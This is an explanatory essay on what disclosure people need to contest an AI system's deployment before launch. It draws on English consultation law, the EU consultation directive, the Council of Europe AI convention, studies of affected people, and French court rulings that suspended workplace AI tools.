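# What People Need to Be Told to Contest an AI Deployment Before It Happens

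## What it means to contest a system before it is used

Contesting the deployment of an AI system means challenging whether an organisation should use the system at all, or on what terms. Suppose a company tells its 300 call-centre workers, in a short email, that a new tool arrives next month. The tool will process every call, give each worker a score out of 100, and pass the scores to the managers who set bonuses. Workers who think this is a bad idea have about four weeks to argue against it, and how well they can do so depends largely on what the company tells them in that time.

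Companies, councils and government agencies bring in systems like this one to rank job applicants, check benefit claims or watch public places. A system's affected parties are the people whose work, rights, money, safety or surroundings it may change, whether or not they use it. Disclosure is the information the organisation gives to them, their representatives or the public. The email is a disclosure too, though it gives little information. Several bodies of law, some much older than current AI, require organisations to disclose more and to hear objections before they act.

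### Appealing a decision and contesting a deployment

Once the tool is running, a worker who scores 54 can ask why. If she is told that long silences lowered her score, she can reply that the customer database was slow that afternoon, and a manager can correct the score. She is appealing one decision rather than contesting the use of the tool, and an explanation of that decision is most of what she needs.

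A colleague who thinks the company should not score calls at all needs to know how often the tool gets a call wrong, whether workers with strong accents or those on the complaints line score lower, and whose calls the vendor tested it on. They also need to know what managers will do with a low score and whether anyone considered checking a sample of calls by hand instead. Before launch there is no score to explain, and explaining a single score of 54 would not answer these questions anyway, because they concern the scores as a whole or the company's plans for them.

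*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which followed a two-day workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates, lists several ways automated decisions at US government agencies can go wrong. A developer may have trained the system on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data. The automated steps may depart from the law or policy behind the programme. The data about a person may be wrong, or accurate but irrelevant. An official may misread an unclear recommendation. And a probabilistic tool makes some errors even when everyone does their job properly. A person given an explanation of her own case can catch a wrong fact about herself, and perhaps a misreading, but she can't detect bias or error rates because they show up only across many cases, and she has only her own.

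The explanation of a single decision occasionally discredits a whole system. A worker who learns that the tool infers "warmth" from the pitch of a voice has a fair argument against using it on anybody. Landau and colleagues also want agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw that calls for redesign or withdrawal. But by then the system has already been wrong about many people. So they ask for two separate notices. The public should get one before an agency decides to adopt automation, with enough information to support a challenge to the system as a whole. Each individual should get another when an automated process has helped to decide their case. They also say that designers should always consider not deploying the system.

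*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) reviews academic work on contesting AI and shows that it divides in much the same place. Lyons and colleagues modelled contestation as a process that starts after the system has made a decision. The person receives notice of the decision and of the chance to contest it, gets an explanation, lodges a challenge and obtains a review. Almada argued for intervening earlier, so that people can contest the hypotheses and design choices behind a system at each stage of its development.

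### Three legal standards for sufficient information

English judges worked out a standard for consultation in a case about schools. In 1985 the High Court quashed a decision by Brent, a London borough, to close two of them, because Brent had consulted unlawfully, particularly with the parents. The judge adopted four criteria that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) recounts, and lawyers now call them the Gunning criteria after the name of the case:

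- The authority must consult "at a time when proposals are still at a formative stage".
- It must give "sufficient reasons for any proposal to permit of intelligent consideration and response".
- It must allow adequate time for that consideration and response.
- It must conscientiously take the results into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court applied these criteria in 2014, in a dispute over council tax relief in Haringey, another London borough, and held that they govern any duty to consult, whether under statute or common law. Haringey had consulted residents on a draft scheme that cut the relief by between 18% and 22%. The consultation was defective because, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014), it mentioned no other option. Under *Moseley, Regina (on The Application of) v London Borough of Haringey*, the council should have given residents an outline of the realistic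 alternatives and the main reasons for its choice, as well as the draft. Purchase, commenting on the judgment, thought that authorities could generally still consult on one preferred option, but would often have to disclose considerably more about the options they had rejected than lawyers had previously understood.

According to the Legal Action Group, the criteria also cover voluntary consultations, and a breach usually allows a court to quash the decision that followed. But they govern only how public authorities consult once a consultation is due or under way, so they don't apply to a private call centre.

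If the call centre is in the EU, its workers can look instead to *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which sets minimum rights to information and consultation. Each member state applies it either to undertakings with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. Article 2 defines information as data that the employer passes to the employees' representatives so that they can "acquaint themselves with the subject matter" and examine it. Because this definition depends on what the representatives can do with the data, a brochure that leaves them unable to examine the plan would not, on a natural reading, count as information.

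Article 4(3) requires the employer to inform the representatives "at such time, in such fashion and with such content as are appropriate" for them to "conduct an adequate study" and, where necessary, prepare for consultation. Four weeks before a fixed launch date leaves little time to receive the information, study it and then consult. During consultation, the representatives can meet the employer, give an opinion and get a response with reasons. Where a decision is likely to bring "substantial changes in work organisation" or in contractual relations, the two sides must consult with a view to reaching an agreement. If they fail to agree, nothing in the directive stops the employer from going ahead.

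The European Union text also does not mention technology, so an employer can argue that a scoring tool is not a substantial change. Article 6 excuses the employer, in specific cases, from disclosures that would by objective criteria seriously harm the business, although member states must provide for a court or an authority to review the refusal.

Only the most recent of the three standards, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, was written for AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Article 14 covers systems that could significantly affect human rights. States that join must ensure that relevant information about these systems is documented and, where appropriate, reaches the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions that the system made or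 substantially informed and, "where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself". The treaty therefore distinguishes between contesting a decision and contesting a deployment.

The *Explanatory Report* (2024) to the Council of Europe's AI convention stresses that Article 14 does not cover every AI system and that each state judges for itself which systems significantly affect rights. Nor does Article 14 set a deadline for providing the information. It belongs to a chapter on remedies for human rights violations, which suggests complaints about systems already in operation. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. A scoring tool already on the market would presumably still be covered. Article 16 does more for the period before launch. It commits states to risk management that includes,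 where appropriate, testing before first use and considering the views of people whose rights are at stake. States must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of at least three months. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and declared that it would apply it to private companies through its AI Act. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November showed no further ratifications as of late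 that month. The convention therefore has two of the five ratifications it needs, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards the three required from member states.

All three texts leave open what counts as adequate time or an appropriate moment. The legal scholars Kaminski and Urban offer useful terms for this problem in their 2021 work on a right to contest AI, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises. They sort such rights into four archetypes along two axes. On the first, a contestation *rule* settles the details in advance, such as the form of notice and the deadlines for complaining and answering, while a contestation *standard* establishes only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to later decision-makers. On the second, a *substantive* right includes grounds on which a challenge can succeed, while a *procedural* right gives people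 a process without necessarily tying it to any such ground.

Kaminski and Urban had decisions about individuals in mind, but the scheme fits deployments well enough. The Gunning criteria and the directive are both fairly close to the procedural standard, since they prescribe steps but set no number of days and no test that a bad scoring tool would fail. Article 14 is also a standard, but its link to human rights makes it somewhat more substantive. As a result, people learn what "sufficient" means mainly through disputes, after an employer or council has disclosed too little.

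### Six questions for every case

Taken together, the three standards suggest six questions to ask about any disclosure. No single one of them deals properly with all six.

1. What did the organisation disclose? The English cases call for reasons and alternatives. The drafters of the Council of Europe convention name a system's purpose, its known limitations, the assumptions behind its design, and the data used to train and test it as things that transparency may cover. The call-centre workers have the name of a tool and a date, and no error rates.

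2. When did it disclose this? Gunning requires a formative stage, the directive enough time for a study. If the company has already signed a three-year contract with the vendor, the workers' four weeks are worth much less than they look.

3. Who received it? Under the directive the information goes to employees' representatives, under Article 14 to affected persons, and Landau and colleagues would add the general public. The email went to the staff, and nobody wrote to the customers, whose voices the tool will also process.

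4. What expert help did the recipients have? The law is weakest here. The directive mentions experts only to bind them to confidentiality, and contains no right to one. Yet Landau and colleagues expect that challengers will in some cases have to examine methods, criteria, code and data with expert analysis of their own. At the call centre, somebody has to pay the statistician.

5. Did the organisation have to reply? An English authority must take the responses conscientiously into account, and an employer under the directive must give a response with reasons. The workers might propose a six-month trial with no bonuses attached, and it matters whether the company has to explain a refusal.

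6. Could anyone delay or stop the system? The possibilities run from nothing, through a court order, to co-determination, which is the right of a works council (a body that a company's employees elect to represent them) to agree or refuse. If the workers' representatives object in week three, the tool may still go live in week four.

The answers to these questions affect each other. Four weeks is ample for a two-page notice but close to useless for a technical file that none of its recipients can read. Environmental impact assessment raises much the same questions about roads and dams. The legal texts do not settle the first question, because what affected people ask to know is an empirical matter, and researchers have asked them directly.

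### Disclosure without power

A sceptic will answer that disclosure changes little if people have no power over the decision. Under the directive, the company can hand over the entire technical file, hold two meetings, write a reasoned reply and switch the tool on as planned. It will then be in a stronger position if anyone sues. Haringey is also an awkward case for those who believe in disclosure, because the residents' side won unanimously but the court declined to order a fresh consultation, on the ground that it would be disproportionate.

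Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a related argument about private companies whose algorithms govern what people can see and do. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that publishes reasoned opinions on how the company moderates content. Abiri accepts that such procedures can reduce arbitrariness and justify *how* a company uses its power, but he argues that they cannot justify the company having that power, because no political community gave it. He is writing about legitimacy rather than workplace consultation, but his argument also applies to the scoring tool, because a fair procedure for discussing the tool still leaves the company to decide whether to use it.

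A lack of money can also keep people from contesting a system. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* reports on the same workshop that produced the recommendations for US agencies, where a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it automated its assessment of people's needs. The article attributes the difficulty to opaque letters and trade secrecy, but also to the imbalance of resources between a citizen and a government, which clearer letters would not fix.

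The reply is that people cannot use power well without information. If the call-centre workers' representatives had a veto but only the vendor's brochure to go on, they could refuse every tool, including ones that would help their members, or accept whatever arrived. They could not bargain for a version that treats accents fairly, because they would not know that the present one doesn't. The drafters of the Council of Europe convention worried about a more basic problem, that people may never become aware that a system has affected their rights, in which case no procedure can help them. Abiri also takes this side, arguing that people cannot judge whether anyone is exercising power over them rightfully without reasons they can follow.

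The sceptic seems right that disclosure is a poor substitute for a say in the decision, but the law ties information to power more closely than the objection allows. A court overturned Brent's decision to close two schools because the council had consulted the parents badly, and French courts have suspended workplace AI tools because employers had not finished consulting. In cases like these, the duty to inform lets workers or residents delay a plan, and they may have no other way to do so. Much therefore depends on what a court will do about inadequate disclosure. An employer has a much stronger reason to send the technical file early if a court could suspend the launch than if it would only issue a declaration, as in Haringey's case.

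## Studies of what affected people ask to know

In the summer of 2023, researchers at Delft University of Technology asked 21 people who had let their homes to tourists to imagine that a city's AI system had flagged them for doing so illegally (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*). Amsterdam had proposed such a system in 2019 to score reports of illegal holiday lets so that civil servants could decide which to investigate, but had not put it into use by January 2024. Participants saw an invented news story, then a letter with a first warning, a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers then showed them an information sheet summarised from Amsterdam's public register of algorithms, to see whether it changed what they wanted to contest.

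Everyone first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed features that had raised the risk score, including "street code" (+3.87) and the anonymity of the report (+2.5), but this satisfied almost nobody. One participant asked whether the city was saying that they had broken the rules or only that they probably had, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes most explanation of AI as technical, narrow and disconnected from any possibility of change, and the list of weights fits that description well.

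Most participants wanted only to clear their own name. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined that they had never rented out the property, because that would be hard to prove.

Their other requests depended on how much they knew about AI. The researchers had recruited seven people each with low, medium and high AI literacy. Those with low literacy mostly had no interest in how the model worked, since they did not see what they could do with the answer. People with medium literacy also asked about the data because they were concerned about bias, discrimination and privacy. Only those who had worked on AI fairness wanted details of the model and its development, and they were ready to challenge its weights, choice of features and robustness. Yet participants at every level were inclined to contest whether the city could lawfully use AI for this purpose, an objection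 to the deployment that they could make without knowing the model's weights.

Participants also wanted things that no document provides. Many asked for a third party with legal and technical knowledge who could ask questions on their behalf. Participants thought that challenging the system itself would be feasible mainly if they acted as a group. A few suggested certification or a trial period before launch. One proposed half-hour video calls early in development, in which the research team would show affected people the system's data sources, potential harms and performance.

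All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The sheet they read gave little detail, and its only information on performance was that the model "can approximate reality quite well", with no error rate. A few participants admitted that they would not have read it outside an interview. But some found their objections to the system only by reading the sheet, which suggests that disclosure can change what people contest as well as how well they argue.

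### Voting on a system before its launch

The holiday-let letter arrives after the system has run. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) came closer to studying a decision before launch in *Information That Matters*. They told 24 people they were part of a small citizens' referendum on whether to adopt a system, let them question a researcher for half an hour, and then asked them to answer yes or no. Half considered an algorithm for scoring jobseekers' chances of employment, which Austria's public employment agency had put on hold in 2021 after privacy objections. The other half considered a wristband that tracks older people's movements and raises an alarm if they fall. The participants included jobseekers and retired people, as well as employment counsellors, care workers and a doctor, who would be likely to use the systems.

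For the second fifteen minutes, participants also had a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. The list covered the training data, the output, the likely mistakes and the reliability of the predictions. But it left out much of what bears on whether to adopt a system at all, because it contained none of the participants' questions about the setting: what the organisation intends, who is responsible, what happens after deployment, how the tool will affect relations between people, how someone could misuse it and what it costs.

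Eleven of the twelve people who considered the wristband voted for it. On the employment algorithm, five voted yes and six voted no, with no vote recorded for the twelfth. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the deployment, while those who saw low risks asked how the system operates. An employer who thinks a scoring tool is harmless may therefore explain how it works when worried staff want to know what it is for.

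Participants felt more confident after hearing the answers, but their understanding was uneven. Some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how much they had understood, and some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. Participants voted only once, at the end, so the researchers cannot tell whether the answers changed any votes.

### Housing applicants and the people who help them

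In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied how people near Chennai in India and around Boston in the United States contest refusals of land and housing. Officials in both places make these decisions without algorithms, but governments and others are developing algorithms for such decisions, so the researchers wanted to know what contesting them is already like. Near Chennai, they spoke to 20 land deed applicants from the Irula, an Indigenous community, as well as to officials and staff of an NGO that helps the applicants. Around Boston, they interviewed six applicants, two case managers, three lawyers and four housing officials.

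The researchers concluded that clear and usable information is necessary but not sufficient. One Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, was refused priority status and won her appeal with her case manager's help. She told the interviewers that she still did not understand why the authority had refused her. Everyone in the Delft interviews put the reason for a decision first, but she won without understanding it because somebody else understood it for her. She also said that she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody.

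People also faced obstacles that had little to do with explanations. Applicants around Boston generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority. A case manager there caught staff asking a client for information that state regulations did not require, which an applicant alone would probably have missed. Residents of one Indian village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. An NGO's coordinators accompanied people to meetings and sent letters from several families at once, but people still feared retaliation.

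Karusala and colleagues reached the villages through the NGO and began recruiting in Boston with lawyers and case managers. The study therefore probably underrepresents people who gave up without getting help, and it can't show how often applicants succeed on their own.

### The information people requested

The table lists what participants in the three studies asked for or tried to find out. "Lets" stands for the interviews by Yurrita and colleagues, "votes" for the mock referendum by Schmude and colleagues, and "housing" for the fieldwork by Karusala and colleagues.

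| Information | Concerns | Study |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for an adverse decision, with proof | One decision | Lets |
| The features that raised a person's score | One decision | Lets |
| The steps and documents that an application or appeal requires | One decision | Housing |
| The law or policy behind the decision | Both | Lets |
| Similar cases, and errors that recur across them | Both | Lets |
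| How the system would handle a particular example | Both | Votes |
| The purpose of introducing the system | Deployment | Votes |
| The consequences, including for relations between people | Deployment | Votes |
| How staff will use it and how it fits existing work | Deployment | Votes |
| Who is responsible for it | Deployment | Lets, votes |
| How its makers developed it | Deployment | Lets, votes |
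| The source and quality of its data | Deployment | Lets, votes |
| The features it considers, and why | Deployment | Votes |
| Its likely mistakes, reliability and limits | Deployment | Votes |
| Ways to misuse it | Deployment | Votes |
| Its cost | Deployment | Votes |

Neither Schmude's list of questions nor the Delft summary of information needs includes the other options the organisation considered. English law treats these as important, and the UK Supreme Court faulted Haringey for leaving them out. The mock referendum offered one system and a ballot with two answers, which gave participants little reason to ask about alternatives. People may need to learn that there were alternatives before they think to ask about them.

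### Why an explanation gives weak grounds for a challenge

Much technical research addresses the second row of the table. Explanation methods describe which inputs drove a model's output, or which changes would have altered it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses formal proofs rather than participants to determine what the common methods can establish.

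Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose probability of repayment, given the facts it considers, is above a threshold. By its own standard, it has wrongly refused an applicant if her true probability given those facts is above the threshold but the model's estimate is not. Suppose also that an explanation indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances of approval. This seems absurd, and if she is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, the model's estimates are wrong for some applicants similar to her, though they may still be right for her. Since most models make some errors, the bank can accept her point and keep its decision.

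Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal: errors in the bank's data about her, relevant evidence that the model didn't use, and disagreement between equally good models. Developers could usually have trained many models that perform about as well as the one they chose, and these may differ about her. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 accept her, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model drawn from that set then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, provided that her data are accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer its own model.

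The argument leaves aside challenges to the bank's threshold or its principles. But the test of equally good models could serve a wider purpose. If the models disagree about a large share of all applicants, everyone affected has a reason to question the use of any one of them. The bank could publish that share before launch.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue on philosophical grounds for separating the two kinds of information. They examine counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result, such as earning $5,000 more. The explanation "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" gives a rejected applicant strong grounds to demand a review. But it doesn't by itself prove discrimination against a whole group, and similar average results across groups don't prove that the model treated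 the applicant fairly.

The applicant also depends on the company to provide the right counterfactual. Several can be true at once, so the company can tell her that more experience would have helped without mentioning that being of a different race would have helped too. Checking every combination of suspect features soon takes too much computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions.

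For the use of a model as a whole, they propose that developers and the organisations that use the model must show that it is reliable, that experts produce the evidence through validation and audits, and that the public is entitled to assurance that this evidence exists and meets proper standards. That seems reasonable for error rates, and the people in Delft's study who wanted an independent third party might well agree. It works less well for questions about purpose, cost or consequences. Participants in the mock referendum, who had little or no previous experience of AI, asked about all of these, and an expert's assurance would not have answered their questions.

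### Whether the information would change an outcome

Interviews and hypothetical scenarios can't settle what people need to be told to contest a planned system. Nobody in the Delft study stood to lose €21,750, and no organisation had to act on the mock referendum, whereas the benefit recipients Amsterdam consulted about its welfare fraud model were responding to a real plan. Yurrita Semperena, who led the Delft interview study, also ran a crowdsourced experiment. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025) reports that explanations and appeal mechanisms made people judge a decision process as fairer, but a process can seem fairer and still produce the same decision. None of these researchers ran a direct test, which would give two groups different disclosures about the same planned system and track what the organisation did next.

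*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 real disputes drawn from an incident database, earlier research and the news. People contested single outputs, the design of systems, the institutions behind them, and whether AI should be used in a given setting at all. Institutions tended to resist by denying responsibility or harm, restricting who could bring a challenge, defending the algorithm, withholding information, or making small and slow concessions.

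Secrecy sometimes began before there was a working system. In a dispute over a data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, the company required non-disclosure agreements that kept elected representatives from telling residents the details. In Idaho, plaintiffs challenged the state's Medicaid agency without first obtaining its secret budget formula. They used their lack of information to argue that the state had given them no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-mandated replacement for the formula, but the state had still not fully implemented it by 2026.

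Campaigns against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and against Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government were organised and visible, but both stalled. Pi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the harm had not yet happened and to demands that threatened core institutional interests. By contrast, the UK government dropped its algorithm for A-level grades within the year, because the harm was immediate, the responsibility was clear and an alternative was available. People who object before launch usually cannot point to immediate harm. Pi and colleagues suggest that they may get further by first building up evidence and procedural safeguards, for example through coordinated freedom of information requests.

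This picture may be too gloomy, because the cases come from public sources. If an organisation disclosed its plan early, heard a good objection and quietly dropped the plan, there would probably be no lawsuit or news story for the researchers to find.

There is also evidence that full information can be of little help. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports six cases involving online platforms in which the algorithm was fully scrutinized. All six failed because of legal doctrine, an obstacle that a more detailed account of the algorithm would not have removed. The paper still argues for access to evidence before litigation, so that a refused borrower could check her data, test whether changes would alter the result and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Most disputes never reach a court, and in those disputes such evidence might persuade somebody.

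## French works councils and the suspension of AI tools

Since February 2025, French judges have suspended AI tools at an insurer, a trade press publisher, a public broadcaster and a software company because the employer had not consulted its works council, the *comité social et économique* (CSE), or had not waited for the consultation to end. The judges did not have to assess the quality of the software. A CSE can delay a launch because the Labour Code requires the employer to take certain steps first.

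### The steps before a launch

Suppose the call centre that plans to score its workers' calls is in France and has more than 50 employees. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that an employer of this size must consult its works council when it introduces new technologies. The duty comes from Article L. 2312-8 of the Labour Code, which covers the organisation, management and general running of a business and lists examples. Nearly all the disputes over AI concern the fourth example. In the translation given by French Business Law's *Article L2312-8 of the French Labour Code*, it covers "the introduction of new technologies" and major changes to working conditions or to health and safety. The employer must also consult on the environmental consequences of such measures.

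A scoring tool also monitors employees' activity, so a second provision applies. According to French Business Law's *Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code*, an employer must consult the council before deciding to use monitoring techniques. For recruitment aids and automated personnel management, the same article requires the employer only to inform the council, so the council has no right to give an opinion first.

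Consultation has to come before the decision. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), an order about two AI tools at the broadcaster France Télévisions, summarises the case law on what "before" means. The employer must consult before management commits the company to anything definite enough to affect its organisation. A decision counts even if its details are still open, as long as later talks about them could not reopen the principle. By that standard, a call centre that consulted after signing a three-year contract with the vendor would probably have done so too late.

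Article L. 2312-15 entitles the council to precise written information, enough time to examine it, and a reasoned reply from the employer to its observations. After the council gives its opinion, the employer must explain what it did in response and why. The procedure can delay a launch by a month, or by two if the council appoints an expert, according to Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*. A guide by the union federation Solidaires states that the employer pays 80% of the cost of an expert on new technology and the council pays 20%.

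If the employer's documents are incomplete, the council can ask the president of the local civil court to order the missing ones, in a fast-track procedure on the merits. But this request "does not have the effect of extending the period" for the council's opinion, according to the translation of the article in French Business Law's *Article L2312-15*. The article doesn't explain why, but presumably a council could otherwise postpone any project by asking for one more document. Because the rule also lets an employer use up the council's time by answering slowly, the judge may extend the period if the council has had particular difficulty getting the information it needs. Under a 2020 judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, the council must apply before the original period expires, so a council that spends seven weeks of a two-month period sending reminders has less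 than two weeks left to apply. Under the same judgment, the new period starts when the missing documents arrive.

If the employer skips the consultation or launches the tool before it ends, the council instead goes to the *juge des référés*, who makes urgent interim orders. The council argues that the launch is a manifestly unlawful disturbance, meaning an obvious breach of a legal rule. The judge can order the employer to consult and suspend the tool in the meantime.

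### The CS Group case

CS Group France, an information systems and software company, employs 2,241 people. Two of its business units used Whoz, a program in which employees record their skills and generate CVs. The licence was due to end on 7 November 2025, and management planned to replace Whoz with two other programs, Napta and Cornerstone Skills. The company told the central works council of the plan on 17 September, for information only. The same day, the council asked for a full consultation, voted to appoint an expert and asked the company to postpone the rollout. The council sued in November, and the company paused the rollout until the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre ruled (*Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026*, 2026).

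The company argued that it was neither introducing new technology nor changing working conditions. Whoz already used AI to suggest skills, search by synonym and help write CVs, and the company said that the new programs did the same things and that employees could still choose whether to use them. The council replied that the AI performed at an unprecedented level and would now reach the whole company and affect training, careers and possibly pay.

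The company made the stronger case about the technology. The council based its claim about performance on the website that advertised the programs. The company produced its contracts for all three programs and an email from Napta, sent six days before the hearing, that listed the functions in use at CS Group: skills profiles, a search engine for matching people to projects, and CV export. The judge concluded that these functions did not substantially exceed what Whoz had offered. She also pointed out that the email came only from Napta, so it proved little about Cornerstone Skills.

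The company lost because of what its managers said at the 17 September meeting. According to the minutes, they said that adoption would be "inevitable" and that managers would encourage their teams to use the programs, which they did not present as optional. The programs would cover all employees, where previously they had covered only the two units. The data would be used in annual reviews, in assigning staff to projects and in deciding on training. Management confirmed at the same meeting that it had not used Whoz in individual reviews. The judge held that the rollout therefore introduced new technologies that affected working conditions, and that the company had plainly breached Article L. 2312-8.

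She ordered the company to open a consultation and to suspend both programs until it had consulted the council. Each order carried a penalty of €500 a day for non-compliance, starting a month after the ruling was formally served. The penalties could run for at most 90 days, so the company risked no more than €90,000 in total. The council had asked for €1,000 a day.

The council had also asked the judge to make the company accept the expert and hand over the documents the expert wanted. She declined to rule on this because such requests belong to the fast-track procedure under Article L. 2312-15, not to interim proceedings. As a fallback, the council had proposed that a court-appointed expert analyse the algorithms and report within two months on whether the programs could evaluate or monitor staff. The judge did not consider this proposal because the main claim had succeeded. More than four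 months after the September meeting, the council had won a halt to the rollout, but the ruling gave it no technical documents.

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, a commentary by a law firm that writes mainly for employers, concludes that a tool's effects on work now count for more than its technical novelty. It finds this legally debatable, since a strict reading of "introduction of new technologies" would have let the company treat the change as an upgrade. A works council can meet this test more easily than a technical one, because its members heard management explain how it would use the results, even if they don't know how the software infers a skill.

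### New to the company

The other French rulings on AI tools apply much the same articles to quite different software.

| Ruling | Tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 16 January 2024 | Platform for logging time spent on tasks | Consultation required before the trial |
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Several applications at an insurer | Suspended |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Writing and transcription tools at a trade press publisher | Suspended |
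| Paris, 2 September 2025 | New version of an HR chatbot at France Télévisions | No consultation required |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | Generative AI platform at France Télévisions | Suspended |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Napta and Cornerstone Skills at CS Group | Suspended |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Microsoft's Copilot 365 | No consultation required |
| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | General chatbots and an editorial assistant at a media company | Suspended |

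The Créteil judge was the first to hold expressly that AI is a new technology within the meaning of Article L. 2312-8, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. The publisher's tools polished the style of articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts. The publisher had repeatedly refused to negotiate a framework for using them. The judge thought it clear that such tools could affect the working conditions of people who write for a living, but let the publisher's internal working groups on AI continue, so the company could keep studying the tools while nobody used them.

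In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the defence that everyone already uses AI tools, as Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports. A specialist media company had written an IT policy on the use of ChatGPT and similar tools, and had put its own editorial assistant on the intranet to transcribe recordings, correct texts and suggest headlines. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it may be in the industry. Some staff had been using AI on their own initiative, but this did not help the employer's case. This is the only appeal ruling in the table, so it probably carries more weight than the lower courts' interim orders.

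France Télévisions is the most instructive of the earlier cases, because the same judge reached opposite results on two tools. The first, Raiponse, is a chatbot that answers employees' questions about human resources. The council had given an opinion on it in June 2022. In March 2025 the company introduced a second version, based on a large language model, and the council's minutes recorded a worry that the chatbot might misinterpret the rules and lead employees to give up rights. The judge replied that this risk was not new, because the first version had answered correctly only about 85% of the time. She found no proof that the technology had changed or that the company had added functions that could affect workers, so she ruled that it did not have to consult the council again.

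That reasoning is not very convincing. No one can infer from the old version's accuracy how often the new one is wrong, or on which subjects, and a language model can fail in ways that an older chatbot did not. The company also argued that suspension was impossible because the vendor had stopped maintaining the first version on 28 February. If that was right, it was already too late to return to the earlier system when the council sued in May.

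The second tool, MedIAGen, gives staff secure access to generative AI products and lets them build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company wanted to open it to everyone. The company described MedIAGen as a simple interface that nobody had to use, but the judge treated the wider rollout as part of a first introduction because the company had not consulted the council in 2024. She accepted that nobody yet knew precisely how the platform would affect jobs, but found it enough that it could affect how people worked.

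She based this on a change in the wording of the law. Until the end of 2017, the Code required consultation on projects to introduce new technology only if they were major and likely to affect employment, qualifications, pay, training or working conditions. The current article mentions new technologies without either condition. In her reading, an employer must consult whenever a new technology is liable to have some effect on the workers' situation.

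Together, the Raiponse and CS Group rulings suggest that an employer may not have to consult the works council again when it changes a tool's underlying model, provided the council has already given an opinion and the tool keeps its old purpose. The employer will probably have to consult again if it extends the tool to more people or starts using its output in decisions about them.

### The pilot-phase problem

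Employers often say they need not consult the works council because a tool is only on trial. *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA* (Despax, 2026) lists this among the usual grounds for refusing, along with the claims that the employer is merely making a new tool available or updating an old one. The argument has some merit, since the employer may have nothing definite to put to the council before a trial, and a trial is the best way to find out how a tool performs with the company's own staff and data. But a company can still call it a trial while it trains whole departments, reorganises work around the tool and signs the contract.

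Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) describes a January 2024 ruling by a Paris judge on an employer's temporary test of a platform. Staff entered the time they spent on each task, for comparison with a standard time that the system had pre-filled. The judge said that an employer need not consult its works council before a preliminary study. But this company had already decided to introduce a new system for measuring employees' engagement, so the trial was part of carrying out that decision and the company should have consulted the council first.

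The Nanterre court applied a similar distinction in February 2025. A repost of the order, *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2025), identifies the employer as MetLife Europe and lists Finovox and Synthesia among its tools. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA* gives the dates. The company told the council about the project in January 2024 and refused its repeated requests for a consultation. The council sued on 17 June, and the company opened a consultation on 26 September. On 19 November the council went back to court because staff were already using the applications.

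The company answered that it was still testing the tools, but the judge ruled that the pilot was a first implementation because it had lasted several months and involved, at least partially, all the employees concerned. According to Ogletree Deakins, everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, and the company had trained the entire communications department to use Synthesia.

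The company also argued that there was nothing left to suspend because the two-month consultation had ended with a negative opinion. Semaine sociale Lamy notes that the judge rejected this because the council had applied one week before the two months were up, while the consultation was still open.

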